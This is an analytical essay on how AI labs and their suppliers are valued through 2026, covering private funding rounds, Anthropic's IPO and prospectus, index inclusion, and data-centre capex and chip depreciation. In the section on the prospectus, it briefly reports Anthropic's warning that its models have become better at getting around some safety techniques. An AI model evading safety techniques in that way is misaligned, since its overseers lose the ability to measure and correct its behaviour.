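Anthropic's valuation rose mainly because its revenue grew. Between September 2023 and February 2026, its valuation rose about 25-fold and its revenue about 140-fold, so investors paid far less for each dollar of sales in 2026 than in 2023. By May, the valuation was two and a half times its February level. Annualised revenue would have had to reach about $36 billion that month to keep the valuation at 27 times revenue. Annualised revenue was $81 billion by October, according to Aschenbrenner's letter, and the November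 listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 19 times that.

OpenAI's multiple rose in only one of the intervals measurable from the table, October 2024 to March 2025, when its valuation grew by 91% and its revenue by 76%. Over the following year, its valuation grew 2.8-fold and its revenue 3.3-fold. That year's $552 billion increase in valuation included $122 billion of the new investors' own cash, which was not a gain for anyone.

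Lab valuations follow sales more closely than they would if investors were mainly betting on AGI. The pattern fits investors who value a fast-growing software business and add something for what it might become. It does not prove that they give AGI little weight, because sales are also evidence that the models can do paid work, which might lead investors to raise their estimate of the odds of AGI. Revenue multiples also normally fall as companies grow, because a business with $1 billion of revenue can grow a hundredfold much more easily than one with $50 billion.

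### Labs with nothing to sell

The valuations of a few labs rest almost entirely on the hope of AGI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said it would release no product before a safe superintelligence. It reportedly raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion more in April 2025 at $32 billion. Its valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, without any sales.

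Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. The company was a few months old and had no product, so investors were valuing its founding team and plans at $10 billion, excluding the cash they put in. That October it launched Tinker, a service for adapting open-weight models. This made Thinking Machines a more ordinary investment, because it might find customers even if its technology stays well short of AGI.

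Under the previous section's assumptions, even a very small chance of success can justify these prices. A $50 trillion payoff in ten years, discounted at 15%, is worth about $12.4 trillion today. A $32 billion price is therefore justified if the chance of that payoff is about 0.26%, or one in 390, even if the company is worthless in every other case. If the lab issues 10% more shares each year, the required chance rises to about 0.67%. If the payoff is also $5 trillion instead of $50 trillion, the required chance is 6.7%, which is high for a small lab competing with companies that can spend many times as much.

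Investors in such a lab might also recover their money without superintelligence if a larger company bought it for its researchers, and liquidation preferences could then matter a great deal. If Safe Superintelligence's investors hold ordinary preferences over the roughly $3 billion of those two rounds, a takeover at $3 billion would repay them in full and leave nothing for the founders and employees, even though the company had lost more than 90% of its headline value. The fewer sales a lab has, the more an investor should care about these terms, and the less its headline valuation indicates what the whole company is worth.

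### OpenAI's round of late 2026

OpenAI has substantial revenue, but in autumn 2026 it still struggled to sell shares at the price it wanted. It had planned to list, but in June Bloomberg reported that it might wait until 2027, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). Altman reportedly wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13%. In August Friar, OpenAI's CFO, told staff that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner and called a listing "another fundraise", a remark reported by CNBC and repeated in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). She said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility over when to list.

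In September, investors initiated talks with OpenAI at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, the Financial Times reported on the 15th. The New York Times reported a day later that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, as Dina recounts. OpenAI cited demand for its coding tool Codex and its newest models. It then sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more.

On 22 October CNBC and Bloomberg reported that the valuation had come down from that price to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round. Some investors had objected to the higher figure, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). The company was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the Emirates. CNBC gave the $1.25 trillion as a pre-money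 valuation and the Financial Times gave it as post-money, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). The difference is small because the round would raise at most $30 billion.

OpenAI gave investors until Friday 30 October to commit. AI shares fell sharply that day, some investors reduced their allocations, and the company cut its fundraising target to $20 billion. A week later it closed on the first $11 billion, with SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX taking part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The $852 billion valuation from March is still that of OpenAI's last completed round, but it is no longer the most recent price investors have paid.

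On 1 December, the Financial Times reported, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, that OpenAI had extended the window for commitments and was struggling to raise the rest of the money. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relays one adviser's account that no wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Accounts of the Financial Times report still give the total as $11 billion, although 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) had cited a CNBC figure of $15 billion on 12 November. Both could be right if another $4 billion arrived after the first closing. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

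Investors had several reasons to hesitate, few of which concerned AGI. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) summarises their complaints to the Financial Times about unclear accounts and fast spending. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic had lost from operations in its entire history. In September OpenAI had also told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. Relative to sales, the lower valuation of $1.25 trillion was therefore more expensive, at 25 times the new revenue figure, than $1.4 trillion had been at about 20 times the old one.

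Weak demand mostly reduced the amount OpenAI raised, rather than its valuation. A seller on a stock exchange who cannot find enough buyers has to accept a lower price, while a private company can keep its price, take money from whoever agrees to it and leave the round open. The $1.25 trillion valuation is 47% above March's, but it is based on the sale of less than 1% of the company, compared with 14% in March. SoftBank, one of the buyers, also stood to gain from a higher valuation because it already had a large stake. It had expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October. If that sum reflects March's price, the new valuation adds about $30 billion to it on paper, more than OpenAI was trying to raise.

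## How the stock market prices AI companies

In November 2026, OpenAI sold fewer shares to avoid lowering its price. Anthropic, its main rival, listed on a stock exchange that month and had to find a price at which investors would buy more than $80 billion of shares at once. Investors have repriced the company every trading day since.

### How a public offering finds its price

A company that wants to list in the United States sends a draft registration statement, known as a Form S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. Anthropic submitted its draft confidentially on 1 June. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which describes the company's accounts, risks and governance. The company must make the form public at least 15 days before its managers start touring to meet investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October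 with the price range left blank.

The company and its banks then announce a price range, and the banks record in an order book how many shares each investor wants and at what price. Suppose a company offers 100 shares at $8 to $10, and investors order 250 shares at $8, 160 at $9 and 110 at $10. The company could sell all 100 shares at $10, but the banks may still recommend $9 because a first-day rise keeps their regular customers happy. The company and the banks negotiate the final price, using the orders as a guide.

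On 10 November, Anthropic set its IPO price range at $70 to $78 a share. The top of the range implied a value of about $1.4 trillion, whereas investors had heard figures close to $2 trillion six weeks earlier, according to Dina's *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique told Reuters that setting the price lower than people expect lets investors bid it up. Investors did so, and by 15 November orders had reached nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026). Anthropic raised the price to $83 and the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million. The orders exaggerated demand, though, because an investor who expects to receive a seventh of an order has a reason to request seven times as many shares as they want.

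The banks also had an option to buy 147 million more shares from Anthropic at the offer price, less their fee. Banks usually sell such extra shares at the start, before they own them. If the price then falls, they buy the shares they owe on the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they use the option instead. Anthropic's banks used the full option within two days, which raised more money for the company but removed one possible source of support for the share price, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) pointed out.

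A listing is a harder test than a private round, partly because buyers know more. In June the data company PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic 8.2 out of 10, but three of its five criteria depended on figures the company had not yet published. A prospectus contains audited accounts, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Public buyers also lack the liquidation preferences and guaranteed returns that can make a high headline price safer for private investors. Once trading starts, unhappy shareholders can sell and pessimists can sell short, while a pessimist about a private lab can only decline to invest.

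The test is imperfect because Anthropic's public sale covered only about 6% of the company and the banks decided who received shares. Seven business partners, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price, according to Anthropic (2026). Some of them sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so they can profit from its spending even if the shares perform poorly.

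### Anthropic's accounts and its warnings

| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | November 2026 | June 2026 |
| Valuation at the offer price | $1.49 trillion | $1.77 trillion |
| Raised in the initial sale | $81.3 billion | $75 billion |
| Raised including the banks' extra shares | $93.5 billion | $86.2 billion |
| Pages of risk factors | 93 of 335 | 38 of more than 250 |
| Business | AI models | Rockets, satellites and AI models |

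Anthropic's $1.49 trillion valuation is fully diluted, meaning it includes stock options and restricted shares that employees have yet to convert into ordinary shares. At the top of the original range, excluding these would have cut the valuation from $1.4 trillion to about $1 trillion. The larger figure is more useful to a buyer because the holders of most of those shares will eventually be entitled to part of the profits.

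Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports first-half revenue of $16.2 billion, which leaves $17.0 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion annualised. The $81 billion in Aschenbrenner's letter is a later figure, based on October alone, after a rise of $10 billion in one month.

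Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, three times its revenue. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The loss on these notes grew as Anthropic's prospects appeared to improve. If a company borrows $100 through a note that converts into ten shares worth $10 each, and the shares rise to $30, it owes shares worth $300 and records a $200 loss, although no cash has left the business.

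Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half and held $131 billion in cash. The offering and the placement added nearly $118 billion before fees, bringing its cash to about a sixth of the $1.49 trillion valuation. By November, the company had promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. AP's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) warned that it would probably run through its cash quickly unless it could raise more.

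The prospectus presents a version of the AGI thesis. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Its models already write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Anthropic is therefore asking public shareholders to finance much the same feedback loop that Aschenbrenner described in 2024.

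Anthropic warns in the same document that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may make it harder to measure how well they follow its intentions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, writes that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these the wildest risk factors in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz, by contrast, complained that the document mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. The number of pages spent on risks is weak evidence either way, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

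More ordinary risks are easier to price. Anthropic must make minimum payments under some computing contracts regardless of demand for its models, but its customers can cut their usage quickly. If it misses certain payments, other lenders may be able to demand early repayment. It is also fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, which an appeals panel upheld in September.

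Shareholders in Anthropic would have little power to change its course. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh profit against its stated mission. The company advises buyers not to think of the purchase "in purely transactional terms," much as OpenAI suggested that early investors treat their money as a donation.

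### Trading since the listing

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and rose as high as $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at $97.17 on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). At that price, the shares sold in the offering were worth about $16 billion more than investors had paid for them. Anthropic could have raised much of that sum by pricing the shares higher, though perhaps with a greater risk of the offering failing in a falling market.

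The next day the shares fell 8.5%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026). Dina noted in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026) that employees had been free to sell a tenth of their holdings from the first day. This added to supply. By 3 December the price had recovered to $119.68, 44% above the offer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). That price implies a fully diluted value of about $2.15 trillion.

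The rise interrupted the fall in Anthropic's revenue multiple over its private rounds. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the multiple at 20.5 in May, when the company had annualised revenue of $47 billion. The multiple was lower still at the offer price, but by 3 December it had risen to nearly 27, based on October's annualised revenue. Trading in about 118 million shares that day, less than 1% of the fully diluted total, set the value of the whole company.

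SpaceX's larger valuation is harder to connect with AGI, because its share price covers both xAI, the lab that Elon Musk founded, and a rocket and satellite business. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), published by a platform that trades private shares, reports that SpaceX's filing disclosed a contract for Anthropic, a rival lab, to pay $1.25 billion a month for xAI's computing power. At that rate, SpaceX would receive $15 billion a year from Anthropic regardless of which lab had the better models.

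### What a $1.5 trillion price requires

A reverse discounted cash flow analysis starts with a price and works back to the profits that would justify it. Suppose investors want a return of 12% a year from Anthropic and receive no dividends. Over five years, a $1.5 trillion valuation must grow to $2.64 trillion ($1.5 trillion × 1.12^5). If investors then value the company at 25 times its yearly profit, it needs a yearly profit of about $106 billion. At a profit margin of 30%, that requires $352 billion of revenue. Annualised revenue is now $68 billion, so it would have to grow 39% a year.

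The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Profit needed | Revenue needed | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $106 billion | $352 billion | 39% |
| 15% return instead of 12% | $121 billion | $402 billion | 43% |
| 5% more shares every year | $135 billion | $450 billion | 46% |
| Price of 3 December ($2.15 trillion) | $152 billion | $505 billion | 49% |
| 15 times profit instead of 25 | $176 billion | $587 billion | 54% |
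| 50% chance that the shares become worthless | $211 billion | $705 billion | 60% |
| 11% margin instead of 30% | $106 billion | $961 billion | 70% |
| Ten years instead of five | $186 billion | $621 billion | 25% |

The revenue in the basic case looks attainable. Nvidia already sells more than that, at $96 billion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew about 45% in the third quarter, a pace that Mowshowitz considered disappointing, and at that rate it would reach the required level in a little over a year. Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, but Anthropic has five years to reach that level.

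The margin is the harder assumption. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, and adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as stock-based pay. If 11% were its final profit margin, it would need $961 billion of revenue, nearly as much as Aschenbrenner expects OpenAI and Anthropic to earn together at the end of 2027. A buyer at $83 was therefore relying more on cheaper computing or stronger pricing power than on growth in demand.

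The basic case does not require AGI. Revenue of $352 billion is about 1.2% of the world's white-collar pay, which a very good set of office tools might capture. Investors may still have paid for a chance of AGI. In the earlier example, the company has a 3% chance of being worth $50 trillion in ten years. Discounted at 12%, and ignoring dilution, that chance is worth about $480 billion today. The ordinary business then has to be worth only about $1.02 trillion, which revenue growth of 29% a year would justify. A price of $1.5 trillion is therefore equally consistent with expecting 39% growth and no AGI, or 29% growth and a small chance of AGI.

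### Stand-ins for the labs

Until 2026, public investors could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. They bought shares in companies whose fortunes depended on the labs, and some of these shares reacted very differently when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The first US trading day after the release and Huang's declaration of AGI was Tuesday 8 September.

| Company | Connection to the labs | Share price on 8 September |
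|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI chips and depends heavily on OpenAI | Up 15% |
| SoftBank | Owns a large stake in OpenAI | Up 2% |
| Oracle | Rents computing power to OpenAI | Up |
| Nvidia | Sells chips to labs and data-centre companies | Down 2% |

CoreWeave had the most to gain from good news about OpenAI. Roytburg reported that investors had worried about CoreWeave's debt for months, but debt magnifies gains as well as losses, as it had for Aschenbrenner's fund. If a company has assets worth $100 and owes $80, its shareholders' stake is worth $20. If better news about its main customer then raises the value of the assets by 3%, to $103, the shareholders' stake rises by 15%, to $23.

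Nvidia gains less when one lab overtakes another, because it supplies competing labs too. It had also just forecast $108 billion of revenue for the next quarter, so investors already expected very high demand. Luria called Nvidia "too big to grow" and said traders sell its shares to buy something like CoreWeave. This would explain why Nvidia could fall on news that seemed good for chip sales, but he offered no trading records to show that the same investors sold Nvidia and bought CoreWeave.

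Economists usually study such reactions by estimating how a share would have moved without the news. If the market rises 1% and a share normally moves twice as much as the market, 13 percentage points of a 15% gain can be attributed to the news. They average over many events because any one day brings other news. In the case of Astra, SoftBank's Tuesday gain may have been only part of its reaction, because it trades in Tokyo, which was open on the Monday while New York was closed. Halperin thinks share prices reflect too many things to be a good measure of AGI expectations, and prefers real interest rates.

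Anthropic's listing made it easier to see that AI infrastructure stocks are weak stand-ins for the AI labs. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reports that infrastructure shares surged on 23 November because Huang was returning to Nvidia, which he had left earlier that month, while Anthropic's shares fell. Moadel attributes the fall partly to Anthropic's unusual governance and the supply of shares that holders could sell. Without Anthropic's share price for comparison, an investor might have mistaken Nvidia's rise that day for growing confidence in the labs.

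### How index funds become buyers

Many people will own shares in AI labs without deciding to. An index fund holds the shares in an index, such as the S&P 500, in proportion to each company's size. When the index provider adds a company, the fund has to buy its shares at the market price, usually by selling a little of everything else. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reported that index funds and American workplace pension plans would gain exposure to Anthropic over time.

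Most large stock indexes count only a company's tradeable shares, known as the free float, because funds that track the index could otherwise need more shares than they could buy. Suppose these funds own 20% of the tradeable shares of every company in an index, and a company worth $1.5 trillion joins with only $100 billion of its shares available to trade. If the index counted the full $1.5 trillion, the funds would need about $300 billion of shares, three times what is available. If it counts only the free float, the funds need about $20 billion.

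The funds have to buy again as the free float grows. Founders, employees and early investors usually agree to a lock-up, which stops them from selling most of their shares for some months after a listing. If the end of the lock-up raised the free float in the example to $500 billion, the funds would need to buy about $80 billion more. They would have to buy whether or not their managers thought the price was sensible, at a time when the people who know the company best were free to sell. Other traders can predict this demand and buy early, so part of the price rise may happen before the funds buy.

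The European Central Bank (ECB) treats this as a question of financial stability. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, includes a special feature on the risks from large IPOs, share issues and passive (index-tracking) investing. In the same issue, the bank warns that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related companies. In an earlier box for the review, Siciliano (2024) examined three ways passive investing could threaten financial stability. Two of these are that it may make shares move together more, because funds buy and sell the whole index at once, and that it may concentrate money in the largest companies, so that one company's bad news affects more savers. The ECB added that euro area investors are exposed mainly through their large holdings of American shares.

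How much this matters depends on how many new shares the market can absorb. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $206 billion in under six months, and OpenAI's listing is still to come. Barclays argues that today's market is deep enough, with more varied sources of capital than in earlier cycles, but concedes that share buybacks may offset less of the new supply than before. Barclays helped run Anthropic's offering, so it has an interest in further listings.

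Anthropic may soon face this kind of demand. Nasdaq will announce changes to the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on its exchange, on 11 December and make them a week later. It has not confirmed whether it will add Anthropic.

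## How data-centre spending enters a valuation

Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing power, and its suppliers must build data centres before they can collect most of that money. Building reduces the suppliers' cash at once but their profit only gradually, while chipmakers count what is spent on their chips as revenue straight away. The gains from a building boom can therefore appear in company profits well before its costs do.

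### One dollar of capital expenditure

Suppose a hyperscaler spends $1 on chips that it expects to use for six years. Its free cash flow falls by $1 at once, but its profit falls by only about 17 cents a year, because depreciation spreads the cost over the six years after the chips go into service. The chipmaker records $1 of revenue on delivery. If the chips cost 30 cents to make, its profit rises by 70 cents.

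The two companies' combined profit therefore rises by about 53 cents in the first year, although the buyer's customers have not yet paid anything for AI. Over the next five years the buyer books the other 83 cents of depreciation, which leaves a combined loss of 30 cents, the cost of making the chips. Only revenue from the buyer's own customers can turn that loss into a gain.

The delay matters more when spending grows quickly. In this example, the buyer doubles its spending twice and then holds it steady.

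| Year | Buyer's spending, which is the supplier's revenue | Buyer's depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $17 |
| 2 | $200 | $50 |
| 3 | $400 | $117 |
| 4 | $400 | $183 |
| 5 | $400 | $250 |

In year 4 the supplier's revenue stops growing, but the buyer's depreciation still rises by 57% and keeps rising until year 8, when it reaches $400. If the buyer stopped buying in year 4, the supplier would lose all of this revenue immediately, while the buyer would still have five years of depreciation ahead.

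Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter it reported in August 2026, up 117% in a year (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). Amazon (2026) reported an operating margin of 13.9% for the third quarter of 2026, the highest in its history, but its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was minus $42.4 billion. An investor who valued Amazon at a multiple of its operating profit would have seen a record quarter, while one who discounted its free cash flow would have had to rely entirely on forecasts of later years.

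Net income can mislead even more, because it can include investment gains as well as income from renting out data centres. In the second quarter Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion, helped by $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains that came mainly from its investments in Anthropic.

### How much the companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined third-quarter capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. Their combined plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720 billion to $740 billion by October. The free cash flow figures in the table come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

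| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Capex plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | −$26 billion | $720–740 billion |

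The research firm TrendForce predicts that nine companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are the four in the table plus Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The five added companies explain most of the gap between TrendForce's 2026 figure and Fitzgerald's. Fitzgerald thinks the four in the table alone will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

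Even for a single company, analysts can count capex in more than one way. Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash during the quarter, but its total capex was $45.2 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). The larger figure includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. Amazon's $78.7 billion also includes them, but its $220 billion plan covers only cash spending, so subtracting one from the other gives the wrong figure for the fourth quarter.

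Some of the spending also has little to do with AI. Amazon's plan covers robots and satellites as well as data centres (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the quarter's capex, or about 65%. Goldman Sachs tried to count only AI-related capex across the whole industry, and estimated about $765 billion for 2026 and $1.6 trillion for 2031 (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*). TrendForce expects its nine companies to spend close to Goldman's 2031 figure in 2027. The two forecasts measure different things, but Goldman's, which dates from May or earlier, now looks low.

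### How far free cash flow has fallen

The four companies' combined free cash flow was negative in the third quarter but positive over twelve months. The quarterly outflow was about $26 billion based on the table's figures, or $25 billion according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). Companies define free cash flow slightly differently. 中财网 reported that cash capex had grown 108% in a year, while operating cash flow had grown 10.4%. Fitzgerald counted a combined inflow of $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $151 billion over the twelve months to June. Another $89 billion fall would make the twelve-month total negative.

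Amazon accounts for about 40% of that decline from June to September. Its own releases show free cash flow of $38.2 billion for 2024 and $11.2 billion for 2025. Free cash flow was $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March 2026, minus $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June, and minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. Meta's quarterly free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

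Besides its capex, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine during the quarter and built up stocks of its own AI chips to sell to other companies, both of which reduced its free cash flow. Without the fine, its free cash flow would have been about minus $4 billion. Microsoft's positive free cash flow was higher than it would otherwise have been, because some outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, which pushed part of its spending into later quarters.

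None of the four is about to run out of money. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips (2026) in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. But their shareholders may have to wait for the cash they were used to. S&P Global Ratings expects the combined free operating cash flow of these four, Oracle and SpaceX to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, 王 reported. In June, Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares to help pay for its data centres, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Its existing shareholders therefore own a smaller part of whatever the data centres earn.

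### What the equipment has to earn

A data centre pays for itself if its revenue covers its running costs and also repays the money spent on it, with a return, before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. Mortgage lenders use the same arithmetic. If equipment costs C, lasts n years and must return r a year, it has to earn this much every year after running costs:

C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

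At a 10% return, $100 of equipment must earn $23 a year if it lasts six years and $40 a year if it lasts three.

| Life of $100 of equipment | No return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $33 | $40 | $44 |
| Four years | $25 | $32 | $35 |
| Six years | $17 | $23 | $26 |

Cutting the chips' life from six years to three increases the requirement far more than raising the return from 10% to 15%, so investors have good reason to argue about how long chips last.

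Delays and idle time also raise the requirement. If chips with a six-year life sit in a warehouse for a year because their building has no electricity, investors are owed $110 by the time the chips start work, and the yearly requirement rises from $23 to $25. If customers then use the chips only 70% of the time, the price for that time has to be about 43% higher. Revenue must also cover running costs. Meta told investors that Muse, its AI agent, takes a great deal of computing power to run, and that the company expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Until it does, higher usage could add more to Meta's costs than to its revenue.

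### How long a chip lasts

Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment, about 65% of what it spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which it depreciates over seven to 40 years. At Microsoft, about three-quarters of the quarter's capex went on short-lived assets, 格隆汇 reported. The annual depreciation on most of this spending therefore depends on an estimate of how quickly computers age.

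Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short* for betting against American mortgages, thinks these estimates of how long chips last are far too generous. He called stretching them "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", Duprey reported. He argues that Nvidia brings out new chips every 12 to 18 months, which shortens the economic life of the old ones. Companies that depreciate chips too slowly report higher profits now and lower ones later. Burry estimated that depreciation would be about $176 billion too low between 2026 and 2028.

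That averages $59 billion a year, or about 11% of the operating profit that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were earning at their third-quarter rate. If investors valued $59 billion of annual profit at 25 times earnings after 20% tax, it would support nearly $1.2 trillion of market value. Burry published his estimate in November 2025, and capex has grown greatly since. If 65% of the four companies' 2026 capex goes on servers and networking equipment, as at Alphabet, depreciating that year's purchases over three years instead of six would add $79 billion to annual expenses.

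The companies reply that old chips still do useful work. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Nadella told a conference on 18 November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Nvidia has an obvious interest in persuading buyers that its chips last, but the rental market supports the claim. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data, which tracks hourly rents for AI chips, said rents for some older chips had risen as newer ones arrived.

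Physical wear does not seem to limit chips to three years either. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, found that Google's cloud business kept Nvidia's P100 chip until nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's kept the V100 until eight years after. These figures somewhat overstate how long any one chip worked, because the company may have bought it well after launch. Zeoli also corrected the often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year for Nvidia's H100. That rate comes from a Meta training run that faulty chips or their memory interrupted 220 times in 54 days, but most such errors need only a restart. At a research computing centre with about 1,000 newer Nvidia chips, staff replaced six, a rate below 1% a year.

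These findings make a three-year life for every chip hard to defend, but they are weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026. Rents rose during a shortage that Kress expects to last at least until early 2028, and Duprey noted that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and reduce demand for older models. A chip bought in 2026 will be only two years old in early 2028, so a six-year depreciation schedule depends on four more years in which customers may have many more chips to choose from.

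Reported profits can also be too high when the assumed life is correct. Zeoli argues that chips earn most of their money early, whereas companies charge the same depreciation every year. If $100 of chips last exactly six years and their earnings fall by 20% a year, they must earn about $35 in the first year and $12 in the sixth to return 10%. After $17 of depreciation, the company reports a first-year profit of $18, although its true return was $10. After three years, the chips' book value is $50, but their remaining earnings are worth only $37.

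American accounting rules might not force the company to correct that figure. Rajgopal explains that a company writes equipment down only if the total undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than the equipment's book value. A company would not write down chips with a book value of $50 if it expected them to bring in $20, $18 and $14 over three years, because the total is $52. Discounted at 10%, the same cash is worth about $44.

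Rajgopal separates whether depreciation is accurate from whether the investment earns enough. A company could depreciate its chips over the right lifetime and still never earn back their cost. He also asks how much of today's capex a company would need just to maintain its current capacity. That depends on how long the chips actually last, not on the lifetime assumed in the accounts. A company with $600 billion of chips has to spend $100 billion a year on replacements if they last six years and $200 billion if they last three. An investor who expects free cash flow to recover once construction slows is assuming replacement spending close to the lower figure.

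### How much revenue the spending needs

Analysts have tried to estimate what the whole industry must earn. In September 2023 David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, published *AI's $200B Question*. He started with the $50 billion a year that Nvidia was on course to earn from data-centre chips. He doubled it to cover the cost of running the chips, then doubled it again so that the companies using them could keep a gross margin of 50%, which brought the total to $200 billion. In June 2024, when Nvidia's expected sales had risen to $150 billion a year, the same method gave him $600 billion, the figure in the title of his second essay.

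With Nvidia's latest data-centre sales of $356 billion a year, Cahn's method now gives $1.4 trillion in required revenue. The amount needed each year is smaller, because his first essay described the total as what one year's chips must bring in over their whole lives. Spread over six years, it comes to about $237 billion a year, though the next year's chips will need revenue of their own. The method leaves out any return for the cloud companies that own the chips, so it understates what their shareholders need.

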